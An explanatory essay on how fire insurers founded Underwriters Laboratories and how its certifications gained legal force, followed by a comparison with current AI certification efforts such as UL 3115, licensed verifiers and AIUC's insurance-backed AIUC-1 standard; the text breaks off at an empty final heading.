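# Underwriters Laboratories and insurer-driven electrical safety as a model for AI certification

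## How did fire insurers come to found Underwriters Laboratories, and how did its approvals gain the force of law?

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organisation that tests products for safety and certifies those that pass. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical goods were likely to start fires in the buildings they insured. Its marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*.

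By the 1920s, an electrician who installed a switch without the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) label could expect both the city's inspector and the insurer's to object, even though no legislature had given UL any authority. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that can take actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as produce text), cites this history as a precedent for its own business.

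A standard is a written set of requirements. Certification is an organization's finding that something meets those requirements, and a listing is UL's published certification of a product.

### Why insurers were already paying

A fire insurer collects regular payments, called premiums, from many property owners and compensates the few whose buildings burn. This is first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own loss. An underwriter is the insurer, or the insurer's employee, who decides which risks to cover, on what terms and at what price. The word goes back to Lloyd's Coffee House in London, where investors wrote their names under the records of the cargoes they guaranteed (Brearley, 1916, *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*). Fire underwriters worked from schedules that put a price on each element of hazard in a building. Owners overpaid if these prices were too high, while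 prices that were too low could leave the insurer without enough money to pay claims.

Electric light upset those schedules because nobody had priced the fires it could cause. An owner who already held an ordinary fire policy could have a building wired, and the insurer then owed compensation for any electrical fire unless the policy contained an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss). Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters in May 1881 that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year New England had seen at least 23 electrical fires, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. These may be the same fires that Earley (2021) describes in *125 and Counting*, which says that the Factory Mutuals, a group of companies that insured New England mills, reported electrical fires in 23 of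 65 mills. That sample is small and comes from one industry, so it cannot be used to estimate national losses, but it shows that electrical fires were happening in property insurers had already agreed to cover.

### Merrill and the Chicago fair

Merrill studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then worked as an electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. He urged the Board to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the Board turned him down.

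Merrill got a second chance in Chicago. The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 had more electrical wiring than any city of the time, much of it close to façades of plaster and jute. *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, recounts that the fair's insurers considered refusing to cover the grounds in 1892. Daniel Burnham, who directed the building works, responded with a stronger fire brigade, a better water supply and stricter inspections than he had planned. Merrill came to inspect the wiring and fire alarms, and the insurers wrote the policies partly because of his inspections.

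Accounts differ on who recruited Merrill. Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955) credits a group of New England insurers, while Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923) names the Chicago Underwriters' Association as his employer. Brearley's book is the more reliable source because Merrill wrote its introduction, and UL's 2016 history also says Chicago insurers recruited him from Boston. The New England version probably grew out of his earlier job.

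Sources also disagree about what the fair showed. The 1955 article describes fires from lamps and wiring as commonplace there, and Wernick, in *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, describes fires that kept breaking out in the jute. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire and so demonstrated that people could use alternating current safely. According to the 2016 history, electrical fires occurred but remained few, which makes the two versions mostly compatible. The fair's deadliest fire killed twelve firemen in the Cold Storage Building, and investigators blamed the design of a smokestack. *Our History* therefore seems right that there was no major electrical fire. It is harder to say how much credit Merrill deserves, because Burnham had strengthened the fire brigade at the same time.

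### The laboratory and its first funders

After the fair, Merrill took a room on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station on Monroe Street. He had about $350 worth of equipment, consisting of a bench, a table, a few chairs and some measuring instruments, and a staff of one helper and a clerk. He signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, a date that Brady's *129 Years* also gives. The report covered an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that the paper would not burn but did absorb water, so it could not serve as electrical insulation. In 1895 he and his assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

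The first money came from Chicago. According to Brearley, the work began for the city's insurers and soon extended to the territory of the Western Union, an insurers' organisation unrelated to the telegraph company. Merrill's operation then took the name Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Later writers give the two sponsors slightly different names, which explains most of the apparent disagreement over who paid. Underwriters Laboratories also counts some electrical manufacturers among the early backers, but Brearley mentions only insurers in describing the founding.

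The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the trade association of American fire insurers, liked the Bureau's reports and voted it a small allowance. The Bureau became a national laboratory because of a different hazard, acetylene gas, which people had begun to use for lighting. The crude generators that produced it tended to explode, and insurers' engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta studied the problem separately and issued conflicting reports. The National Board responded by concentrating the testing in Chicago.

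In 1901 Merrill incorporated the laboratory under an Illinois charter that allowed it to test appliances and to make contracts with their manufacturers "respecting the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations". UL thus advised insurers about other companies' goods. In 1903 the National Board made a larger grant, which paid for a fireproof building, and Merrill later put the insurers' contributions at a quarter of a million dollars. By 1917 manufacturers' fees had replaced that support.

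### The wiring rules

UL judged devices, and its judgments gained the force of law through the rules for installing those devices, which have a separate and older history.

On 19 October 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted seven rules for electric lighting. Jim Lynett, an official of the National Board, reproduced them in a 1950 account that appears in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). Wires needed two coats of approved insulation and 50 per cent more conductivity than the lamps required. Arc lamps needed glass globes to catch sparks, and every building that drew current from outside needed a shut-off at the point of entry. An owner who wanted electric light had to apply for permission and submit a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. The National Board adopted these rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued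 similar ones a month later.

The electrical companies wanted a say in the rules, so in 1890 their trade body, the National Electric Light Association, met representatives of fourteen insurance organisations at Cape May. Together they formed a joint bureau and drafted a code, but the bureau never met again. William Brophy, who gave this account to the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in 1896, complained that this had shut the electrical companies out of every later revision. In 1893 insurers' inspectors formed their own body, the Underwriters' National Electric Association, and published a national code without the electrical companies.

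By 1896, Earley writes, the United States had five incompatible electrical codes. The confusion cost the industry money. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the Light Association, told the conference that power companies often had to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules.

That conference, on 18 and 19 March 1896 in New York, brought insurers together with architects, fire engineers, street railways, telegraph and telephone companies, General Electric and Westinghouse. Merrill attended for the National Board. For comparison, the delegates had the existing American and English codes printed side by side, and a translation of the German rules. They later sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. This work led to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. Delegates from nine national associations had voted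 unanimously to recommend the code, but the insurers issued it in their own name, as the National Board's "rules and requirements".

The delegates of 1896 understood that an insurer could press such rules only on owners who wanted insurance, and only where it knew what work they were having done. Brophy said that legitimate contractors in Boston gave him no difficulty, but that men who undercut them told neither the insurers nor the city's wire inspector about a job and tried to conceal it afterwards. Morris Mead, of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity, said that the underwriters' boards had strong power in some places, but that in others the rules needed legislation and city ordinances behind them. Pittsburgh already had such ordinances, and Mead intended to put any new national rules into his inspectors' manual. Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires.

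Other cities and states adopted the Code in the same way, one by one. Each passed a law that made it compulsory for wiring within its borders, and a public inspector enforced it. In the 1890s, Earley notes, most inspectors still came from the insurance industry. By 1950, according to Lynett, governments across the country had adopted the Code, although by itself it had "no legal or mandatory status whatsoever".

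Meanwhile, control of the Code's text had moved away from the insurers. In 1911 the Underwriters' National Electric Association dissolved, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a non-profit technical body, took over the Code. Merrill was the NFPA's president around that time, so there was some continuity in the people involved. By Lynett's time nearly forty organisations sat on the Code's panels, including trade associations, utilities, labour unions, public authorities and insurers. The NFPA still publishes the Code and revises it every three years, according to IEEE's *National electric code*.

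The word "approved" tied UL to the Code. The 1897 Code called for approved insulation, fuses and circuit breakers, and left many decisions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction", which might be an insurers' bureau or a city office. The department had to decide each time, for instance, what counted as an approved case for a motor. When a city adopted the Code, its inspector therefore had to judge equipment that he usually had no means of testing. Brearley pointed out that the inspector could see whether an electrician had run a wire properly, but could not tell the quality of the rubber around it.

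UL published its first list of approved fittings in 1898, and inspectors came to rely on its lists and labels. In a 1914 agreement, UL, the NFPA and the National Board confirmed that they would cooperate on installation rules and that UL alone would determine whether a device was suitable. Formally, the decision stayed with the public official. Wernick records that UL replaced the word "approved" with "Listed and Inspected" in 1913.

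### The label, and the path of one switch

A list showed only that a maker had once submitted good samples, so a buyer could not know whether the switch in the shop matched them. The Iroquois Theatre fire of December 1903 killed 602 people in Chicago, and the theatre's extinguishers turned out to be tubes holding about ten cents' worth of baking soda. UL Research Institutes count that fire among Merrill's reasons for starting the label service in 1906, though Merrill said in 1914 that the service had started nine years earlier, which would make it 1905. Under this service, UL's inspectors visited the factory, and only goods that matched the tested sample could carry a label.

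*Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints the same speech, in which Merrill called a laboratory test of a sample "of itself, insufficient". By then, 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories, and its inspectors covered about 1,000 factories. Manufacturers had used about 40 million labels the year before, and by 1922 they were using 50 million a month.

Brearley's 1923 book lets us follow a single product, such as a new wall switch, through the whole system. Its anecdotes flatter UL, which held the copyright, but the steps it describes match Merrill's 1914 account.

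The maker applies to UL, typically because customers have begun to ask for the label. No law compels this. He pays whether the switch passes or fails, and around 1916 about half of all products passed. The engineers then put the samples through tests that address five questions:

- whether the switch suits its intended use (one that is safe on a lighting circuit may not be safe on a motor);
- whether it is strong and durable enough;
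- whether the insulation is adequate;
- whether it can overheat;
- whether it can produce a dangerous electric arc.

Brearley mentions one batch of switches that engineers operated six thousand times. They also tested for misuse by tying down the foot-switch of an electric hand dryer, as if somebody had left a bucket on it, to see whether the heat would set fire to anything nearby.

A passing report then went to UL's Electrical Council, which had 48 members by the early 1920s. UL's councils were panels of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance men, and no certification was final without their consent. Insurers therefore still influenced certification after they stopped paying for the tests.

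An engineer then checks that the factory can make the switch as tested, and UL writes a handbook of procedures for the local inspector, with a copy for the maker. The maker gets its first labels only after the inspector has checked the first lot. The inspector then returns regularly, sometimes unannounced, and the maker may not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting UL. One manufacturer with twelve plants in the scheme thought these visits unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. The UL inspectors found that his plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. It took him three years to fix everything.

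Up to this point, the system rests on contract. UL's only sanction is to withhold its label, which matters because buyers value the label. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, dealers bid ten dollars a hundred for a lot of electrical receptacles that they believed UL had listed. When they learned that UL had not listed them, the best bid was four dollars.

The dealers cared about the label because two inspectors would look for it once a contractor had installed the switch. Where the city had adopted the Code, the municipal inspector had public authority to refuse to pass the installation, and he took the label as evidence that the switch itself was sound. The insurance inspector looked for the same label on behalf of the companies, which could charge a higher rate or refuse to issue a policy. Owners without insurance still had to satisfy the city, and insurers could impose their own requirements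 in towns with no electrical ordinance if the owner wanted cover.

### Why competitors could act together

A single insurer that built a testing laboratory would have paid the whole cost, while its rivals would also have benefited from the results, so an association was the natural sponsor. Fire insurers already had associations because they routinely fixed prices together.

Brearley traces the national effort to a meeting of New York's fire insurers on 30 April 1866. American fire losses had jumped from $29 million in 1864 to $43 million in 1865, and rate-cutting had weakened the companies. The insurers appointed a committee to approach insurers in other cities about "uniform rates and commissions", which led to the National Board. Brearley describes the Board as a powerful body that lost its hold over its members, nearly collapsed, and later rebuilt itself around work of public interest,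 such as fire prevention. Local boards of underwriters continued to set rates jointly.

This gave UL's findings more weight than they would have had in an open market. If the main companies in a town priced from one schedule, an owner with poor wiring could not easily find another insurer that would overlook it for the premium. The arrangement also kept prices up, and in most other industries the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 would have made it an illegal cartel. The Act did not apply to insurers because it covered only interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court had held in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce.

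The exemption lasted until 1944. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, the government prosecuted an association of nearly 200 fire insurers for fixing rates in six southern states and using boycotts to make others comply. The Supreme Court ruled that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce after all, and that the Sherman Act applied to it. Within a year, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left insurance regulation to the states and exempted insurers from federal antitrust law to the extent that state law regulated their business. The exemption did not cover boycott, coercion or intimidation. Fire insurers could go on setting rates together, but now under state supervision. By then, manufacturers' fees had funded UL for almost thirty years.

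## What did UL become after insurers stopped paying for it?

The National Board of Fire Underwriters and UL separated their finances in 1917, and both had reasons to want it. C. F. Shallcross of the Board worried that people with a grievance against UL would sue the Board too, and he named three such disputes, over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill disliked press notices from the Board's office that credited the Board with large annual contributions to UL. He wrote that UL's published accounts did not support that claim. According to UL's authorised history, some outsiders also suspected UL of serving the Board's agenda.

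From then on, UL was funded by fees from the companies whose products it tested. A laboratory funded this way has a reason to be lenient if makers who expect to fail can go elsewhere. In 1917, makers of electrical goods mostly could not, because UL had a near monopoly on certifying them. UL also collected its fee whether or not a product passed, so it did not lose the fee by rejecting one. And it took pride in refusing to act as consulting engineer to makers whose products had failed, so it did not earn money by helping products pass its own tests.

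Insurers kept their seats on UL's councils, and Alphonso Dugan, western manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. Their companies still paid for fire losses, so they had reason to object to lax results. But UL's monopoly probably mattered more, because insurers on the councils could insist on hard tests only as long as manufacturers had no easier ones to choose.

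### Consumers and Congress

The system had gaps even while the monopoly lasted. When Merwin Brandon became UL's president in 1959, he toured the country to ask city building inspectors whether they were using UL-listed building materials. Few had heard of the listings. UL sent an engineer on a national tour to explain them.

Congress created a National Commission on Product Safety in 1967, and UL's leaders feared that federal agencies would take over its work. Brandon's successor, Baron Whitaker, reorganised UL the next year. He opened its membership, until then based in the insurance industry, to consumer representatives, public officials and utilities. No single interest could now hold more than a third of the seats on the board of trustees. After surveying consumers and commercial users, UL raised its factory follow-up inspections from one a year to four. Manufacturers had to agree to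 reimburse UL for losses it suffered from marking a product that did not meet its requirements.

Whitaker told Congress that the main benefit of a consumer safety law would come from the "mere existence of the act", which would push industry to act on its own. He had an interest in saying so because he was defending the voluntary system, but UL's conduct fits his argument. It inspected factories more often while Congress was considering alternatives to UL, half a century after insurers had stopped funding it.

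UL then got a chance to write federal rules. In 1975 the new Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household goods, asked for proposals for a mandatory safety standard for television sets and gave UL the job. UL's staff spent 7,000 engineering hours on it and concluded that the country did not need a mandatory standard. They had found the sets reasonably safe and may well have been right, but their conclusion also preserved the voluntary system that UL earned its fees from.

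### How OSHA opened the market

In 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate workplace safety. Its early rules allowed employers to use certain kinds of equipment only if a nationally recognised testing laboratory had approved them, and named two such laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. Factory Mutual's laboratory belonged to the mill insurers who had counted electrical fires in the 1880s, and it is still part of an insurance company.

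In the 1980s a Baltimore rival, MET Laboratories, sued OSHA to have UL's name taken out of the rules, and won. OSHA then wrote general requirements for any laboratory that wanted recognition, with help from UL that, according to Underwriters Laboratories, few people knew about. Under the resulting 1988 regulation, 29 CFR 1910.7, a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) must have the equipment and staff to do the tests, inspect factories to check that production matches the sample, and have a fair procedure for handling complaints. It must also be completely independent of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests and of the employers who use it. UL and Factory Mutual received automatic recognition for five years, and in 1989 MET became the first laboratory to qualify under the new programme.

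OSHA now recognizes about twenty laboratories, including Intertek, CSA and TÜV Rheinland. They can certify products to the standards UL wrote, so a manufacturer can compare prices and waiting times at several laboratories. OSHA treats their marks as equal within the scope of each laboratory's recognition.

When insurers stopped paying for UL, it lost what had probably been its best protection against pressure from its clients. UL had no sales force until the late 1980s, and manufacturers dealt directly with its engineers. In 2001 its trustees hired Loring Knoblauch, the first president from outside the organisation, to improve customer service and returns. He cut 2,400 people, hired 2,500 others and put 400 customer-service agents between the engineers and their clients. His successor, Keith Williams, recalled that UL had become "like a government service in some ways" while its competitors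 were commercial and flexible.

Critics had by then accused UL of being too close to the companies whose products it tested. There is no good evidence that competition made it easier for products to pass. UL's rivals test to the same written standards and OSHA audits them, which limits how lenient they can be to win business, but they can still differ in how thoroughly they examine products.

### From charity to listed company

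On 6 April 2011 UL's trustees approved a plan to move its testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company. The company started work on 1 January 2012, and the non-profit kept research and standards writing. UL's managers wanted access to capital and what they called an "ownership culture" among staff. Williams knew that people would suspect the directors of trying to get rich, as directors had in other conversions. UL answered that the non-profit would own all the shares.

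Since 2022 UL has consisted of three bodies. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit, is the parent. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), also a non-profit, publishes the standards. UL Solutions, a for-profit company, does the testing and awards the UL Mark.

The non-profit ULSE owned all of UL Solutions until April 2024, when the company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. ULSE sold 33.8 million shares at $28 each, for about $946 million, and UL Solutions received none of the money. ULSE kept a class of shares with ten votes each, which left it with about 98 per cent of the votes. It has since sold more shares without giving up control.

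The body that publishes the standards therefore controls the company that earns fees by testing to them. It benefits when that company's shares rise, and so do outside investors, whereas in 1917 nobody could buy a share in UL's fee income. But the sale also gave ULSE a large sum to spend on standards, and a non-profit that holds nearly all the votes can refuse a strategy that would make the Mark less trustworthy. It is unclear whether it would refuse if that reduced the value of its own main asset, because the choice has not yet arisen under the new structure.

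### How well has certification worked?

Underwriters Laboratories credits itself with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths", but it offers no calculation, and no published study appears to have isolated UL's effect. The National Fire Protection Association estimates that wiring, lighting and related equipment were involved in more than 30,000 American home fires a year in the late 2010s. That is few for a country with well over 100 million homes, all full of electrical goods. But UL's labels spread together with the National Electrical Code, public inspectors, better insulation and better fire brigades, any of which could have prevented the same fires.

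Comparing cities that adopted the Code at different times would measure the combined effect of the Code, inspection and UL's label, because a city that adopted the Code usually got an inspector who relied on the label. Comparing products with and without the label would not isolate its effect either, because makers who seek certification may build better products anyway.

Certification's effect is easier to see on a single product. In the 1960s John Drengenberg, a UL engineer, handled a series of Arvin radios. One cracked open in an impact test, far enough for someone to reach in and touch a live part. He told the maker, which reinforced the bottom of the case, and some months later he found the reinforced radio on sale in a Sears store. The story shows how a test can change a design before anyone gets hurt, though it is Drengenberg's own account and nobody knows how many shocks the change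 prevented.

Counterfeiting is indirect evidence that buyers value the Mark. In 1997 US Customs seized more than two million products with false UL Marks, worth over $40 million at retail. UL estimated that counterfeits amounted to less than 0.01 per cent of the 14 billion Marks on that year's new products, or fewer than 1.4 million, but the seizures alone exceeded that number.

The best-known failure involved circuit breakers that carried genuine UL labels. From the 1950s, the Federal Pacific Electric Company sold millions of them under the name Stab-Lok, mostly for American homes. A circuit breaker cuts the current when it gets too high. If the breaker does not trip, the wires can overheat inside the wall, and residents have no warning because everything appears to work.

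Reliance Electric bought Federal Pacific in 1979. The next year it disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained many of its UL listings through deceptive practices, and that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. The CPSC's own tests confirmed that breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests, which check how quickly a breaker trips at a given overload. Reliance maintained that the breakers would still trip reliably under the conditions found in homes. When the CPSC closed its investigation in 1983, it had too little data to accept or refute Reliance's position, and estimated that collecting enough would cost several million dollars. A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had knowingly sold breakers labeled as tested to UL's standards when they had not been.

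UL's factory visits did not stop a manufacturer that was willing to cheat. A new owner that had just taken on the company's liabilities disclosed the cheating. Insurers would have had trouble spotting the defect in their claims, because a breaker that fails to trip makes a fire worse but usually doesn't start it.

Asbestos was a different kind of failure, in which everyone followed the rules. Work by UL, the National Board and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material did resist fire, and Underwriters Laboratories argues that it saved many lives. It also killed people who inhaled its fibres while mining, manufacturing or removing it. The lung disease it caused appeared decades later and would never have shown up in fire insurers' claims.

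### Connected devices and AI

UL has worked on software for years. UL's *What's New* lists a standard for software in programmable components, alongside those for fire hose and electric coffee makers. Two recent ventures took UL further from electrical hardware.

The first was the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary government label for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the programme in March 2024 and left most of its operation to private administrators. In December 2024 it chose UL Solutions as lead administrator, to coordinate the others and recommend standards and test procedures. This was close to UL's old role as a private body whose technical judgment public authorities adopted.

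UL Solutions held the role for a year. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China in mid-2025, and UL Solutions withdrew that December. The ties grew out of its global expansion. UL had inspected Chinese factories since 1980 through a certifier founded by the Chinese government, and in 2003 the two set up a joint venture with laboratories in Suzhou and Beijing. American importers needed someone to inspect those factories, but UL's presence in China became a liability when the company had to vouch for the security of devices in American homes.

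The second venture is UL 3115, a document that sets out requirements for certifying products that contain AI. UL Solutions published it on 31 October 2025. It covers, for example, AI that detects faults in machinery, AI safety functions in circuit breakers, heating and cooling controls, and customer-service applications built on large language models. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* groups the requirements into three categories. The technical requirements cover reliability, risk management and quality management. The ethical requirements cover bias and personal data protection, and the governance requirements cover record-keeping and how the maker manages the product after release.

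Despite its number, UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation" rather than a UL standard. UL Solutions (2025) defines an outline as a set of criteria that the company itself develops for technologies with no established UL standard. Its engineers start by asking customers what worries them and then add hazards they have identified themselves, the chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, told Fortune's Diane Brady (2026) in *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*. A full standard requires consensus from a technical committee (ULSE, 2025). Anyone may take part in that process for free, but only committee members vote (ULSE, 2026). No such committee had approved UL 3115 as a standard by May 2026. That month, Robert Slone, the company's chief scientist, said that something like it might eventually become one, and that an outline was quicker to update in the meantime.

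In an interview in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), Slone said that the company delivers the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. UL Solutions assesses documents that customers submit to show how they built their systems. Slone also said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with a document review unless he meant the customer's own tests. The company's description of the process suggests that he did, since one stage is a review of "design and testing evidence".

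Merrill's engineers had tested the switch itself. A document review can find a missing safeguard or a risk that the maker never considered, and those may be the more likely faults in an AI product. But it relies on the maker to report its own results honestly, and Federal Pacific deceived UL even when UL was testing the hardware. Slone stressed that a certificate applies to one version of a product and one use, at one point in time, and that the company follows up with monitoring and recertification.

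UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March. One went to Qcells for an AI agent that forecasts energy supply and demand at data centres and advises the operators, who stay in control. The other went to Omniconn for a platform that monitors and runs building systems such as cooling. Both are industrial products with a narrow purpose. UL's non-profit side is also working on AI. In November, UL Research Institutes (2026) appointed Kevin Dixon, an AI safety specialist, to lead its Digital Safety Research Institute.

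Insurers have no visible role in UL 3115. Scanlon told Brady that customers were "clamoring" for a standard that would give them confidence with their own customers, whether or not governments regulated AI. The company suggests certification for launching a product, entering new markets or dealing with regulators, and does not mention cheaper insurance.

UL Solutions also sells advice on developing AI to the same market, and the last stage of a UL 3115 evaluation can include "remediation support". In 1916, UL would not have offered such support to a maker whose product had failed. UL Solutions says it has procedures for managing conflicts of interest. In some medical-device programmes, including those where it acts as an approval body under European and British rules, it does not consult for the companies it certifies.

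## Who wants a UL for AI, and what has been built?

UL Solutions certifies AI products, but no insurer backs its certificates. Other people want an AI version of the older UL, though they want to copy different parts of it. Some writers on technological progress admire how insurance made buildings safer at a reasonable cost. Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) want governments to license private bodies that would check AI developers against safety goals. AIUC wants insurers to pay for damage caused by AI agents, so that somebody with money at stake cares whether the tests were any good.

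### Progress writers

Progress studies is a loose movement of writers who ask why living standards rose and how to make them rise faster. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute, one of its best-known figures, read several chapters of Brearley's 1923 book on UL. In Roots of Progress' *What I've been reading, July–August 2023* (2023), he wrote that fire safety seemed an excellent case study in "the unreasonable effectiveness of insurance as a mechanism to drive cost-effective safety improvements".

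Crawford made that remark in a reading list. He did not say that UL had worked without a regulator, and he did not connect UL to AI, although the same list has a long section on AI risk.

He makes a fuller case against regulators in Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, also from 2023. He objects to "review and approval", in which an agency must approve each product before anyone can sell it. The public blames the agency when an approved product kills people, but nobody blames it for delay or credits it with the good that approved products do. So each disaster tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again. American drug law is one of his examples. In 1937 a toxic antibiotic syrup killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required makers to show that new drugs were safe, with automatic approval if the agency did not reply within 60 days. After the thalidomide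 disaster, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked, extended the review period to 180 days and ended automatic approval.

Crawford draws his alternative from factory safety. In the early twentieth century, new liability laws made it easier for injured workers to get compensation, which gave employers a financial reason to fix the causes of accidents. He says injury rates eventually fell by around 90 per cent.

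He does not mention UL in that essay, and government has a large part in his factory example, since it changed who had to pay. He also names building codes as regulation that seems to have improved safety without killing an industry. Such codes gave UL's listings much of their force. His writing supports the claim that an insurer has a better reason than an official to weigh costs against benefits, but not the broader claim that safety can do without a regulator. An insurer loses the premium when it turns away a good customer, while an official loses nothing by refusing a safe product. That account of the incentives seems right to me, but it does not show that insurers could have done without the city inspector.

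The stronger claim long predates progress studies. The libertarian article *What Keeps Us Safe?* (Mises Daily, 1996) praised UL as "an unsung hero of the market economy."

### Licensed verifiers

Under the IVO proposal, a government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies to judge whether AI developers meet them. Developers choose and pay their verifier, and in some versions they get legal protection in return. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Connecticut has taken up the idea as a pilot, and the FRONTIER Act is the federal version.

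This looks more like OSHA's programme of recognised laboratories, which also works without insurers, than like Merrill's laboratory. But OSHA's laboratories test to detailed written standards, whereas an IVO would largely work out for itself how to check whether a broad goal had been met. That freedom would help it keep up with AI but also make it easier to be lenient. A lenient verifier could lose its licence if the government noticed, but it would not have to pay for any resulting accident.

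### AIUC's argument

AIUC's founders want the certificate to come with an insurer that pays for losses. Their essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*, published when the company launched in July 2025, makes the case in four steps.

The case for a UL for AI starts from the premise that insurers who pay for losses will demand standards. An insurer that will owe money if an AI agent leaks customer records has a reason to ask about safeguards before it issues a policy. The usual tools, according to LawAI, are making a safety standard a condition of cover, charging safer clients less, and auditing or monitoring clients. Cyber insurers already examine applicants' security at length before covering them.

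The premise holds only for insurers who expect to pay claims. Fire insurers did, because ordinary policies covered electrical fires. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced and comes from policies written for other purposes, while exclusions are growing. An exclusion protects the insurer without making any agent safer. The founders' argument therefore depends on insurers deliberately selling AI cover, which is AIUC's business.

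Standards in turn make audits possible. An auditor cannot check whether an agent is "safe" without a more specific requirement, such as a ban on giving one customer's records to another. Electrical inspectors had the same difficulty with the word "approved" in the 1897 Code.

Audits are then supposed to let insurers set a price, and this is the hardest step. Fire insurers had records of many burnt buildings, though few of electrical fires. AI agents have a short history of losses and change quickly. The founders answer that an insurer can run simulations and attack an agent to see how it fails. Such tests can produce failures much faster than waiting for accidents. But a price depends on how often failures happen in use and how much each one costs. Suppose an agent leaks data in one of every 10,000 simulated attacks. The test gives the insurer little basis for estimating how many real attacks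 will come or what a leak will cost.

Finally, insurance cover is supposed to speed up adoption, because a company that hesitates to use an agent can see that someone has checked it and will pay if it fails. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Insurance Journal (2025) that every major technological leap, including electricity, was "unlocked by private market insurance". Electricity is a poor example, because mills were using it before insurers could price the risk. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, gives two better examples: online shopping grew after card payments got security rules, and cloud software sold faster once vendors could show a SOC 2 report, an auditor's account of how a firm protects data. Those cases support the value of a trusted certificate, but neither needed an insurer to back it.

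The founders also want the government involved. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a July 2025 essay by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says that Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives", but it also calls for government mandates and backstops. A mandate would require some companies to buy insurance. A backstop is a public promise to pay for losses too large for private insurers. The founders suggest that insurers should cover the first $10 billion or more of losses themselves, so that they still have a reason to price the risk and reduce it. The founders accept that no policy can cover an existential loss.

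Policy research from within AIUC favours an insurance mandate aimed at catastrophes, not routine losses. The proposal would encourage a specialised insurer or a policyholder-owned mutual, and would bar companies from relying solely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. AIUC's version of the precedent therefore gives the state a substantial role, though Kvist stressed market mechanisms and weak state capacity in an interview for Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*. The institute's venture arm backs AIUC.

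### The company and its standard

Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire, in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that his co-founders are Brandon Wang, who had started a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani, a former McKinsey partner who worked with insurers and was later chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The company raised $15 million in a first round led by the investor Nat Friedman. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the other investors. In *AIUC $40m*, a short post that refers to a podcast interview with Kvist, the Australian adviser Neely (2026) writes that AIUC "has raised $40 million", which could mean a new round or the total so far.

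AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, has about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. It draws on the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the EU's AI Act and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and adds auditable requirements specific to agents. AIUC revises it every quarter, and the July 2026 revision included changes for coding agents. The National Electrical Code, by comparison, changes every three years. Frequent revision makes sense for agents, but two certificates issued a year apart may cover different requirements. That will make it harder to use insurance claims to learn which requirements prevent losses.

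Assessment combines an independent audit with red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Schellman, which also does SOC 2 work, is one of the auditors. In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that created SOC 2. AICPA members already audit software companies, so the partnership could give AIUC many more auditors than it could train alone.

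AIUC's red-teaming is closer to Merrill's methods than UL 3115 is, because testers operate the product and try to break it. But no public authority holds AIUC to an independence rule like OSHA's. Buyers have to trust that AIUC does not favour agents built on Anthropic's models, though Mann's investment does not show that it does.

### From test to policy

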